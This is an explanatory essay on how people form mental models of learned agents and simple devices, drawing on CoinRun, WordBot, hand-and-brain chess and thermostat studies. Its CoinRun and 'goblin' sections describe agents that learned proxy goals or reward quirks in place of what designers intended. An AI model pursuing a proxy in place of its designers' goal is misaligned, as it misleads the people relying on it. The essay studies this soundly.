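# How people use learned AI agents without an accurate account of how they work

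## What it means for a mental model to work

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule it acquired through training rather than one written by hand. Lane-keeping systems in cars, opponents in video games, heating controllers that adapt to a household and chatbots that edit code can all be learned agents. Users rarely have an accurate account of how these systems work, so they rely on their own ideas about what the system will do. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction call these ideas mental models. Many mental models are false, but a fair number of the false ones still work, in that the user wins the game, warms the house or gets the code fixed. How a false model can work, and when it stops working, depends a good deal on what "work" means.

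### Where the agent's rule comes from

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In a conventional program, an engineer writes the policy, such as "if the room is below 19 degrees, turn on the boiler". In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the engineer instead writes a reward, a formula that scores what happens. The policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random, and so does the agent's behaviour. As the agent acts and receives rewards, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After many adjustments, an agent in a video game may jump whenever an enemy comes close, even though no engineer wrote that rule.

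Engineers can read every parameter of a network and still not understand how it works, even when the network is very small. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, has studied on toy tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another has 16 internal units, reads ten numbers, and has 432 parameters, few enough to fit on a page. The group has not managed to understand it this well, despite substantial effort.

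By Hilton's strict standard, a researcher has explained a network only if they can work out how accurate it is by reasoning from its structure, without running it on examples. Networks look easier to understand by looser standards. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range, counted separately) have one main job. He offers it as a working hypothesis that networks are far more legible than his field had come to believe. However, knowing what most of the parts respond to does not provide a list of rules for what the whole network will do. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both stepped back from that larger aim, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and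 Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, respectively. Even the makers of a large learned agent do not have the true rules that a user might ask for.

### Intent, behaviour and mechanism

A user can be right about three things: what the designers meant the agent to do, what it does, and how it does it. Because of how the agent was trained, a user can be right about one of these and wrong about another, as a small video game shows.

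In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and it became good at the game. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies as competently as before. The designers had rewarded getting the coin, but the agent's behaviour was closer to going right.

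Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, have watched the agent only on the original levels. Ana thinks it goes for the coin, which is what its designers intended but not how it behaves. Ben correctly thinks it runs to the right-hand end, but wrongly assumes that somebody built it to race. Neither knows anything about the mechanism.

More watching would not help them. Langosco and colleagues write down how an observer could infer an agent's goal from its movements:

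η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here τ is the path the agent took, R is a candidate goal, and η(R) is how plausible that goal seemed beforehand. p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would have taken that path. On the original levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so this probability is the same for Ana's goal and Ben's and cancels when one compares them. Seeing a thousand more of these levels would not change how plausible one goal is relative to the other, though a single level with the coin in the middle could.

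Ben's rule is only roughly true. The researchers worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would still hit it by accident, and the trained agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would. They also had to run further experiments to choose between "it moves right" and "it moves towards a tall wall". The component that picks the agent's actions had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the component that estimates future reward, so the agent hardly had a single inner goal that anyone could describe correctly.

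Designers can close the gap if they know about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere. In other cases, the training leaves the intended goal itself unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

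OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A user who noticed that ChatGPT favoured the word had an accurate model of its behaviour, but would have been mistaken to think that the company had ordered it as a house style. OpenAI had meant to reward a playful "Nerdy" personality, and the reward also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the habit spread in training to answers without that setting as well. Staff traced the cause by counting words and comparing scored outputs, so they studied the system from outside, as a user does, but with far better data.

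### Kinds of mental model

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) defines mental models as internal representations that people build from experience and use to understand, explain and predict things, and then to act. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, uses nearly the same wording, describing them as internal representations that people form of a system as they interact with it.

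Kulesza and colleagues divide mental models into two main kinds. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model covers how and why it works inside. A person can use a computer well for years with only a functional model and still have no idea what to do when it won't turn on. In the music recommender they built, "it plays artists similar to the one I name" is functional knowledge, while knowing that the program judges similarity partly by the words people use about each artist is structural. They also distinguish a model's soundness, meaning its accuracy, from its completeness, which is useful because a person can have a detailed picture of a machine's insides that is entirely wrong.

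A folk theory is an informal explanation of a system that people piece together from experience and from what others say, and that guides what they do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) describe a belief that could serve as one in their research workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. Programmers keep a file called .gitignore, which lists the files that their version-control software should ignore. A user might believe that an AI coding agent cannot read those files either, and so unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. The same belief would cause no trouble on a project with no secrets in those files.

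This is why it helps to distinguish a model's truth from its usefulness. A correct model matches how the system produces its behaviour. An operating model is good enough for its owner's goals, whether or not it is true. For example, a householder with a false theory of the thermostat may still keep the house warm. Ana's belief that the agent seeks the coin is an operating model as long as coins stay at the right-hand end. It is also a proxy rule, a false rule that predicts well because the feature it uses is correlated with what drives the system. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, and Ana makes the reverse mistake by thinking it seeks the coin when it is going right.

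### Three tests, and why they disagree

We can ask three questions about any person's mental model of an agent: does the person reach their goal, can they predict what the agent will do, and can they describe how it works?

Suppose Ana and Ben earn money each time the agent collects a coin. On the original levels, both get paid and both predict the agent's path equally well. If they can choose where the coin goes, Ana may put it in the middle and usually earn nothing, while Ben leaves it by the wall. Neither can explain how the agent turns the picture on the screen into a jump. Ben's model therefore helps him meet his goal and predict what the agent will do, but it doesn't explain the mechanism. Ana's model does as well as Ben's or much worse, depending entirely on which levels are used to test it.

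Knowing how a system works does not guarantee being able to predict what it will do. Hilton's colleagues have every weight of their 432-parameter network and could do each step of its arithmetic by hand. Yet Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough if they could work out the network's accuracy from its structure as well as they can estimate it by testing random examples.

Experiments with people show similar gaps between performance and understanding. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), a guide to evaluating AI systems that explain themselves, cites two older results. Berry and Broadbent found in 1984 that people could control a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. St-Cyr and Burns found in 2002 that people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. Hoffman and colleagues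 would like to use performance as a measure of how good someone's mental model is, but they say researchers must check that this works and not assume it. They suggest analysing the mental models of ten or twelve participants and, if the results line up with performance, relying on performance after that. This saves work, but the CoinRun case shows that agreement on familiar cases does not guarantee agreement on new ones.

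Prediction covers two skills. A player needs to predict the agent's next move, while someone deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice mainly needs to predict its mistakes. Predicting mistakes means knowing the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A person can know this boundary well without knowing what produces it.

### How researchers find out what users think

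Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task. The researchers record and transcribe what they say, then sort the statements into categories. Hoffman and colleagues judge that the method yields rich information but takes a lot of labour. A researcher can also ask questions during the task to focus participants on the point of interest, but the result then depends on the researcher's skill at asking them.

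Researchers usually interview participants after the task, sometimes over a video replay of it. In a variant called teach-back, participants explain the system in their own words, as if to someone else. Interviews reveal beliefs that don't come up during the task, but people overestimate how well they understand complex systems and cannot put some of what they know into words.

A prediction test shows participants a set of cases and asks what the system will do in each. It is quick and easy to score. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking participants for a confidence rating and their reasons, because a correct prediction alone does not show which rule the participant used. They also want a clear rationale for the choice of cases, which is needed because Ana and Ben would both get full marks on a test of ordinary CoinRun levels. In their literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*,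 Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) regard prediction tasks followed by interviews as a promising combination.

Descriptions of a mechanism are harder to score. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate one method with a car's cruise control. They break an expert's explanation into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, and suggest counting how many of these appear in the user's account. This requires an expert who knows how the system works. Such experts exist for cruise control, but the workings of a large neural network are mostly unknown, so a researcher can at best check users' accounts against general facts, such as what information the system receives and how its makers trained it.

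### How unsettled the field is

These methods do not all measure the same thing, and researchers have not agreed on which to use when. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that drew out people's mental models of AI systems. It found the concept fragmented, with some studies evaluating one particular system and others probing lay theories about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is, particularly in work on self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles and on AI that makes or explains predictions. The paper offers nine guidelines for more deliberate practice.

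Sanchez and colleagues add in the workshop proposal that researchers often use "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably, and they leave open whether results from different methods can be compared. Schulz argues in *From Mental Models* that computer science almost always takes the concept of a mental model from two founding texts, and that both are problematic.

"Inaccurate mental model" can mean in one study that people mispredicted a system's behavior, and in another that they misunderstood its internal workings. The term a study uses is not a reliable guide to what it measured. For example, Kulesza and colleagues scored the soundness of participants' mental models by asking which action would best produce a stated result, which is closer to testing whether people can reach goals than whether they can describe mechanisms.

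The old division into functional and structural models has also become too narrow. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found studies that include analogies and framings of the AI system as a kind of person. Someone who treats a chatbot as an eager junior colleague may have no view of how it works internally, so there would be nothing to assess in a test of mechanism. The analogy may still prompt that person to check the chatbot's arithmetic.

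## How players form a first model of an AI opponent or partner

People have expectations of an AI agent before they see it act. Once they start playing, they guess at a rule for its behavior from what they notice, and act on that guess until the agent does something that does not fit the rule. They then adjust the rule or drop it. Researchers have followed this process most closely in games, where every round ends in a clear result and players can think aloud while playing.

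Most of the detail comes from studies of three games. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues studied people playing a word-guessing game with an AI partner (*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*). Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022) watched pairs of students compete against a neural network that guesses what they are drawing (*I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*). Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) gave chess players an AI teammate (*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*).

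These agents were much simpler than current ones. The word-game agent could only exchange single words, the drawing network could only pick from 345 labels, and players could not ask any of them for an explanation. The studies are therefore better evidence about how people reason than about what it is like to work with a modern agent.

### Expectations before the first move

Nargund and colleagues used a variant called hand-and-brain chess, in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move for a piece of that type. The 21 participants, all from a local chess club, chose which role to take on each turn and left the other to the AI. Their teammate was Maia, a program trained to predict human players' moves, including their mistakes. The researchers fixed Maia's skill at the level of an intermediate club player and told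 participants only that it was an AI.

Several participants assumed that Maia was at least competent, and some thought it was stronger than they were. One reasoned that Maia must have the higher rating because their own was low. This was probably true for a weak player, but it didn't help them predict what kind of mistakes Maia would make. A player who trusts odd moves because they come from a strong partner will also trust Maia's blunders.

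In the drawing game, one student draws a secret word and the other types guesses. The pair wins the round if they guess the word before the network does. Villareale and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken an AI course or used AI in their work. Of the 20 students, 18 reported little knowledge of AI and two reported none. Even so, six of the ten pairs based their model of the network mainly on ideas they already had, while the other four based theirs mainly on what they saw in play. A common starting idea was that the network used a database. Pair 9, for instance, thought it compared each drawing with a bank of images.

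That account is wrong about the mechanism. *iNNk* (Villareale, Acosta-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020), the original description of the game, explains that the network learned from tens of millions of labelled drawings that people had made for Google's *Quick, Draw!*. Training on those drawings set the network's parameters. During play, the network doesn't look up any drawings. From the first stroke onwards, it scores each of its 345 words based on the strokes on the canvas, and the game displays the top-scoring word once its score passes a threshold.

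The database idea was still useful because it led players to wonder whose drawings were in it. One student was puzzled that the network had recognised a motorcycle from a sketch that looked nothing like one. The student correctly guessed that the data came from a similar drawing game, in which most people would start a motorcycle the same way.

### First observations and first guesses

Beginners tend to start from appearances. Graham, Zheng and Gonzalez (2006), in *A Cognitive Approach to Game Usability and Design*, tested this with five students who had never played a real-time strategy game. The students played a 40-minute training scenario in *Command & Conquer Generals*, where players command soldiers and vehicles and the game's AI controls their detailed movements. This AI was conventional game code, not a learned agent. The students then saw pictures of seven kinds of unit, two at a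 time, and rated how different the two were. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, turned each student's 21 ratings into a flat map on which units rated as similar lie close together. An expert then judged what the directions on each map stood for.

All five maps followed physical features, two of them only weakly. On one map, the directions appeared to be walking versus riding and ground versus air. Graham and colleagues had predicted this, but their method also made it likely, since people comparing two pictures naturally compare what the pictures show.

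When an agent moves around by itself, people quickly see purposes in it. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of safe squares and holes. The participants could not intervene, and said aloud what they thought was going on. The agent used tabular Q-learning, a method that fits on one line:

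Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The square the agent is on is s, and a is a possible move. Q(s, a) is a table entry that estimates how much reward will follow from making that move on that square. After each move, the program takes the best estimate available from the next square, s′, shrinks it slightly by multiplying it by γ, and adds the reward it has just received, r. It then moves the old entry part of the way towards this sum, and α sets how far. The agent consists of this table and a rule for picking moves from it, usually the move with the highest number.

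The observers attributed much more to the agent than a table of numbers. Of the observers' 264 statements, Hilpert and colleagues counted 23 about the agent's goals, 36 about what it knew, 50 about how it made decisions and 18 about how it learned. One observer thought the agent remembered moving from one tile to another and finding a lake there. The table doesn't record individual trips, but a low number for that move has much the same effect as remembering the lake would.

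Another observer inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible. In the standard version of this game, the agent earns reward only for reaching the exit, not for safety itself. But falling into a hole ends the attempt, so a good policy avoids holes anyway. An observer with this theory would predict the wrong move only in a case such as a choice between a short path beside the holes and a longer one well clear of them. The observer would expect the agent to take the longer path, but an agent that never slips has no reason to do so.

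In a second study, 34 people recruited online watched clips of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. The second robot used a more advanced algorithm suited to continuous movements. Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose from clip to clip, in line with the robots' actual progress. Participants were less accurate about how the robots learned. Some thought that a robot was reasoning, or that it had divided the room into quadrants and was exploring them in order. Although everyone had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning, participants explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning only eight times in 816 answers.

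The questions encouraged some of this. Hilpert and colleagues asked the first group what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the second group what goals and knowledge the robot had. People who are asked about a robot's goals will usually name some. Participants could answer that it had none, and some did. Most answers that the robot lacked knowledge were about the early clips, and almost none were about the last ones.

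### Testing a guess

A player can test a guess by acting on it. In the drawing game, pair 2 had lost several rounds when they noticed the network's guesses jump from "zigzag" to "hedgehog" and wondered whether it was reacting to simple shapes. They began leaving the most recognisable part of each drawing until last, won several rounds, and kept the idea. Pair 3 drew things upside down, kept winning, and concluded that the network could recognise only upright drawings.

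Winning a round is weak evidence for a theory about the network, because a pair can also win when the human guesser happens to be quick. A win also does not show why a trick worked. Pair 4 won several rounds in a row with very simple drawings and decided that the network had learned from photorealistic images, when it had actually learned from hasty sketches.

Some tricks only required players to assume that the network would be good at ordinary drawings and bad at strange ones. In early tests of the game, Villareale and colleagues saw players draw an eye and a pair of drinking glasses for "eyeglasses", or a computer mouse for "mouse". The most common trick was to cover the canvas with crosshatching and stray shapes, which players did so often that the designers added a meter to limit how much ink they could use.

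One chess player devised a cleaner test for when one of their pieces was "hanging", meaning the opponent could capture it for nothing. The player took the role of hand, so that Maia had to name the type of piece to move, and checked whether it named the threatened piece. Because the player already knew the right answer, Maia's choice was informative regardless of how the rest of the game went. But one correct choice could not show that Maia would respond correctly to the next threat, since it imitates human players, who sometimes miss threats.

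### Surprises

In their think-aloud study, Gero and colleagues had 11 people from IBM play the word game alone or in pairs. One side gives one-word hints and the other tries to guess the target word. Each person or pair played five games in each role, with up to ten guesses per game. The AI, called WordBot, had learned from word-association data and then through reinforcement learning.

The researchers sorted 100 remarks into ten categories. The largest, with 18 remarks, covered reactions to unexpected moves. The hints "chill" and "hectic" confused one participant. Another had assumed that WordBot would give only synonyms, but it sometimes gives the opposite of the target word. Players also looked for patterns in its hints (16 remarks), discussed what it knew (14), and wondered what it remembered or how much weight each hint deserved (12).

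Players differed over whom to blame for a strange hint. Some kept justifying plainly unhelpful hints, even when reviewing the finished game. Others blamed the AI at once and were slow to accept that they might have misread it. Players often changed their minds about how WordBot worked when they learned the target word at the end of a round.

The chess players also reacted in different ways. One lost a knight to an early move by the AI and then tried to limit the AI's options. Another could not tell whether its moves were good but kept relying on it in case it was seeing further ahead. Two could not reconcile its sensible moves with its terrible ones and decided it was playing badly on purpose. One of these two believed it was deliberately getting worse as the game went on.

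The researchers had fixed Maia's level, and a program that imitates intermediate players would be expected to mix sound moves with blunders. The sabotage theory was false, but it led both participants to play defensively and try to leave the AI little room to do harm. This is a reasonable way to handle an unreliable partner, whatever makes it unreliable.

But reacting to the AI did not reliably improve play. Nargund and colleagues used a strong chess engine to measure how much each move worsened the team's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The average loss was 79 on turns when the participant had just switched roles and 60 when they had kept their role. Positions were not measurably more critical before the turns with a switch. This does not prove that switching caused the worse moves. Players also switched for reasons unrelated to their view of the AI, such as running short of time.

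### Patching or replacing the model

Villareale and colleagues use two terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget to describe how players respond to new information. Assimilation is fitting the information into the model they already have, and accommodation is changing the model because something no longer fits. Players changed their model mostly after losing a round.

Pair 2 changed their ideas about the network quickly. In their second match they suspected that it looked mainly at the centre of the canvas, so they tried drawing in the corners. When that failed, they decided that it could predict what they were about to draw. They then found that upside-down drawings fooled it, but after a single loss they concluded that it had learned the trick. By the end, they were comparing it to a chess computer that picks up its opponent's patterns. They had expressed 11 distinct ideas about the network,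 while pair 7 expressed only four. But pair 7's ideas became more specific about how the network read a drawing, while pair 2 mostly credited it with more abilities.

According to the original description of the game, the network was trained in advance. The description mentions no learning during play, but it does include a rule that a player could mistake for learning. After any wrong guess, by a human or the network, the game removes that word from the network's options, so each human mistake makes the network's next guess more likely to be right. A player who thought the network was learning from their guesses would still have good reason to guess sparingly, even though they had misunderstood the mechanism.

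Pair 9 built on their earlier findings. They first found that the network was good at obvious drawings, then that it had trouble with several drawings at once. Later they lost a round in which they had drawn a person smaller than a postcard. The person had been large in earlier rounds, so they inferred that the network gave most weight to the largest part of a drawing, and they started to draw bigger distractions. Finally, they concluded that the network did not learn over time and that it chose from a fixed bank of words. Both conclusions fit the published description.

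Villareale and colleagues classed six pairs as building on earlier findings in this way, and four as starting over with each new observation. They recorded only one student whose model did not change. This student, in pair 1, thought throughout that the network took in images and learned from them, a belief too vague for any result to contradict. The student's partner noticed in the last match that the screen displayed a confidence percentage, and decided that the network used it to narrow down its guesses. This was closer to the truth, since the game hides guesses until the network's confidence is high enough.

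The study probably exaggerates how readily people revise a model. After each match, the researcher asked the players whether their strategy had worked, and if they agreed that it had, asked them not to use it in the next match, which kept them looking for new ones. Without this request, two players with a winning strategy might well keep using it and never find out why it works. The interviews also required players to explain the network, which few people do at home unless asked.

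Samples this small can show that a way of thinking occurs, and in some detail. The chess interviews give designers reason to expect that some users will take an erratic AI for a saboteur. However, two such people out of 21 are too few to estimate how many users will do so, especially as the participants were 18 to 29 years old and nearly all men. The split of six pairs to four in the drawing game has the same limitation. The classifications also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who had to infer each model from a conversation in which one partner may have gone along with the other. Game logs offer a partial check, since they record what players did as well as what they said. A questionnaire at the end of a session records only the latest version of a player's model, and Sanchez and colleagues list how to capture models that keep changing as an open question for the field.

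### Do players with better models win more?

Practice alone does not seem to guarantee a better model. After their training day, Graham and colleagues' five novices repeatedly played a 12-minute battle for eight hours in total across four days. The researchers expected the students' maps to shift from what units look like to what they are for. Only one student's map clearly did, grouping units by whether they were good against tanks or against foot soldiers. Two still grouped units by appearance, and the expert could not classify the other two. The researchers suggest that all five students might have made this shift with more time. They recorded wins and losses but did not compare them with the maps, so it is unclear whether the student with the functional map played better.

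Gero and colleagues could make such a comparison in their second study, which had 89 participants from Amazon's online labour platform, Mechanical Turk. WordBot gave the hints, and participants had up to five guesses at each of five or ten target words. They then filled in a survey about how they thought WordBot worked.

To judge the answers, the researchers needed an accurate account of WordBot, and its design did not provide one. For example, WordBot could draw on a database with plenty of facts about Paris, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". They therefore analysed its actual hints as well, and arrived at three components that a model of an AI agent should cover:

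- **Global behaviour** is how the agent plays overall. WordBot remembers nothing from earlier rounds and rarely adjusts its hints after a wrong guess.
- **Knowledge distribution** is what it knows about different topics. About 35% of its hints about places were bad, compared with 11% of those about food, and it knew nothing of pop culture.
- **Local behaviour** is what individual hints are like. For instance, 29% were synonyms and 11% were antonyms.

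Participants who played ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who played five. Answers did differ between "winners", who won at least the median number of rounds, and "losers", who won fewer. In the table, a higher score means stronger agreement, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | p |
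|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its hints based on guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 |
| Remembers past games | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | .16 |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | .09 |
| Knows about food and cooking | 4.4 | 4.8 | .26 |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | .62 |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 |

Players who lost were more likely than winners to think that WordBot adapted to them and remembered earlier games, though it did neither. They also overestimated how often it gave antonyms. This is some evidence that the accuracy of a user's model matters, at least if accurate beliefs helped people win.

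Knowing that WordBot hardly ever adjusts its hints could plausibly have helped players, because they would then treat each hint as a separate clue to the same word. Players who think it does adjust them will read the second hint as a comment on their first guess. One participant in the think-aloud study worked this out during play and decided that all four hints so far deserved equal attention.

Winning or losing could also have influenced participants' survey answers, since they filled in the survey after playing. A player who fails has seen several hints that followed wrong guesses, while one who gets the word on the second hint has seen only one, so the player who fails has had more opportunity to imagine a connection between guesses and hints. A third factor, such as paying close attention, could also have produced both the wins and the better answers. Age, education, being a native English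 speaker, and familiarity with word games did not predict winning, but none of these measures attention.

Another weakness of the survey is that a habit of agreeing would look like an inaccurate model of WordBot, because most of the statements credited it with something it did badly or not at all. Losers agreed more than winners with all seven statements, including the one about food, a subject on which WordBot was decent. They may have overrated its abilities in general, or they may have been readier to agree with any statement.

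The chess study offers some evidence that the result of a game can affect players' opinions of an AI. Everyone had the same AI teammate, yet those who won their game rated the team's cohesion at 2.8 out of 6, and the rest rated it at 1.9. Winners also reported more trust, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A general tendency for winners to think better of the AI does not explain the WordBot result, however, because in that game the losers credited the AI with more. An experiment could settle the matter by telling a random half of the players beforehand that WordBot does not adapt, and seeing whether they win more often than the others.

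If accurate beliefs helped players win, they were beliefs about what WordBot does. The survey items that separated winners from losers concerned its behavior, such as whether it responds to a wrong guess. A player could learn this without knowing anything about neural networks, and familiarity with machine learning or coding did not predict who won.

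## Why a wrong model can lead to the right action

People can use a device well despite a false belief about how it works, and the best-known example is the home thermostat. Engineers design these simple controllers by hand and know exactly how they work, so researchers can say with confidence which of a householder's beliefs are wrong.

### Two theories of the thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, studied how ordinary Americans think their thermostats work. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy use in general, and on eight in-depth interviews with 12 people about keeping warm. He also had hourly thermostat settings that Princeton University had collected over two years from 26 New Jersey townhouses, but no interviews with the residents.

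Kempton found two folk theories. People who hold the feedback theory think that the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer. Heating engineers regard this account as simplified but essentially correct. People who hold the valve theory think that the thermostat works like the knob on a gas cooker, so that a higher setting makes the furnace give out more heat per minute. Few home furnaces worked this way.

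Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, gave the clearest account of the valve theory, comparing the thermostat to a car's accelerator pedal. He believed that a house stays at a steady temperature because the person at the dial balances the heat coming in against the heat escaping. During the interview he remembered that his parents' furnace switched itself on and off at night, and he suggested that some advanced thermostats might measure the temperature. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

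Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but he had only 12 informants, two of whom described it in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of people in 38 new houses, 62% said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would set it above the temperature they wanted, depending on what they had first been asked about similar situations. If earlier questions can shift the answer that much, some of those students probably had no settled theory. Kempton suspected that most people combine the valve and feedback theories.

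In the New Jersey records, one household changed its thermostat mainly around 8 a.m., noon and early evening, as one would expect of people who choose the temperature they want. Another changed it at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, with settings from 61 to 85°F (16 to 29°C). Kempton interpreted the second household as valve theorists, though he noted that a family disagreement about the temperature could produce the same record.

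### How well each theory guides the householder

Kempton then asked how well each theory serves someone who wants to be comfortable without spending too much. The table sets out his comparison.

| Situation | Valve theory suggests | Simple feedback theory suggests | What happens in the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather turns colder | Turn it up | Leave it alone | In many houses some rooms get colder, so turning it up helps |
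| Someone comes in from outside to a cold house | Set it high, then turn it down | Set it to the final temperature | The air warms no faster, but extra warmth afterwards improves comfort |
| The household wants to use less fuel | Turn it down | No direct advice | Lower settings use less fuel |
| Everyone goes to bed | Turn it down | Some people conclude that this saves nothing | Turning it down saves fuel |
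| The household wants a steady temperature | Keep adjusting it | Set it and leave it | The thermostat does the work |

The valve theory is wrong about how fast the air warms up. But when the air first reaches a comfortable temperature, a person who has just come in still has cold skin and clothes, and loses heat by infrared radiation to the cold walls and furniture. A period of warmer air makes up for this. A valve theorist who sets the thermostat high and turns it down later gets that warmer air without thinking about radiation. Kempton based this argument on a thought experiment and said the effects still needed to be measured.

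Turning the heating down at night matters more for fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in it. He argued that if the house and everything in it cooled from 65 to 55°F (18 to 13°C), warming it all up again would take more fuel than keeping it at 65. He understood the thermostat but had left out heat loss. Over any period,

heat from the furnace = heat lost to the outside + heat gained by the house and its contents

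If the house is as warm at the end of the day as it was at the start, the last term is zero. In the morning, the furnace only replaces heat that it did not supply while the house was cooling. The household saves because a house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Suppose it is 0°C outside. A house held at 18°C all day loses heat in proportion to 18 × 24 = 432. If it averages 15°C for eight of those hours, the figure is 18 × 16 + 15 × 8 = 408, or about 6% less. A valve theorist can reach the same conclusion without this arithmetic, because they think a lower setting means a smaller flow of heat.

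The valve theory also has drawbacks. It encourages people to keep adjusting a device that regulates itself, and someone who turns it up and forgets to turn it down again will waste energy. Kempton still thought it would be risky to convert everyone to the feedback theory. People would save some effort, but if many of them then reasoned like the husband and stopped turning the heating down at night, they would lose far more than they gained.

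### Is the true theory really a handicap?

One objection to this comparison is that a person who knows the thermostat is a switch can still turn it up because they feel cold after coming in from the snow, or because the back bedroom is chilly in January. Both actions are consistent with the feedback theory. Someone who holds the valve theory could also make the husband's mistake, by reasoning that the furnace will have to work harder in the morning.

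The objection holds against the stronger claim, that the false theory guides people better than the true one, but not against the weaker claim, that people can heat a house acceptably with a false theory. How people use a thermostat depends on all their beliefs about houses and warmth, and Kempton's evidence that people who hold the feedback theory misjudge night-time savings consists of a few interviews. He partly concedes the point when he says that the feedback theory would work if people added a theory of heat loss to it, though he replies that the combination may be more complicated than most people would bother to learn.

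Kempton also gave two reasons for preferring the feedback theory. People choose it of their own accord when they can see the heating system operating, and they can correct its mistakes by adding to it, as the husband could have done by learning about heat loss. The valve theory, by contrast, needs makeshift repairs or complete replacement. Bill, for example, believed that turning the dial right up would heat the house faster, but he often held back because he felt it was sinful, and so used the thermostat as a feedback theorist would.

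### Beliefs and behaviour in later studies

*Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss* reports a follow-up study that combined interviews with two years of instrument measurements in the same seven Michigan houses. Kempton proposed that a mistaken belief matters only if it makes people needlessly uncomfortable, causes them pointless effort or wastes energy.

In one of the houses, a nutritionist whom Kempton calls Jonelle lived with her mother and three grandchildren. The family set the thermostat anywhere from 50 to 86°F (10 to 30°C), turning it up when the house cooled to about 70°F (21°C) and down when it rose above 80°F (27°C). Jonelle knew that the furnace came on when the house got cold, but she also thought that high settings produced a hotter flame, as in an oven. Her method took more attention than leaving the dial alone, but it worked, and Kempton found no evidence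 that it wasted energy. A rough calculation that allowed for the weather suggests the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the thermostat at one slightly higher setting all day. The comparison covers only one house, and its occupants changed, so it cannot show which method uses less energy.

The same study found a false belief that "had no measurable consequences". Everyone who gave a clear answer thought that a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of heated space, when in fact it loses heat through its outer surfaces. Their belief wrongly implies that closing off a room in the middle of the house would save fuel. But the rooms these families closed off all had outside walls, so closing them did save fuel. The belief could still mislead someone choosing between closing an ordinary room with one outside wall and closing a slightly smaller extension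 with three.

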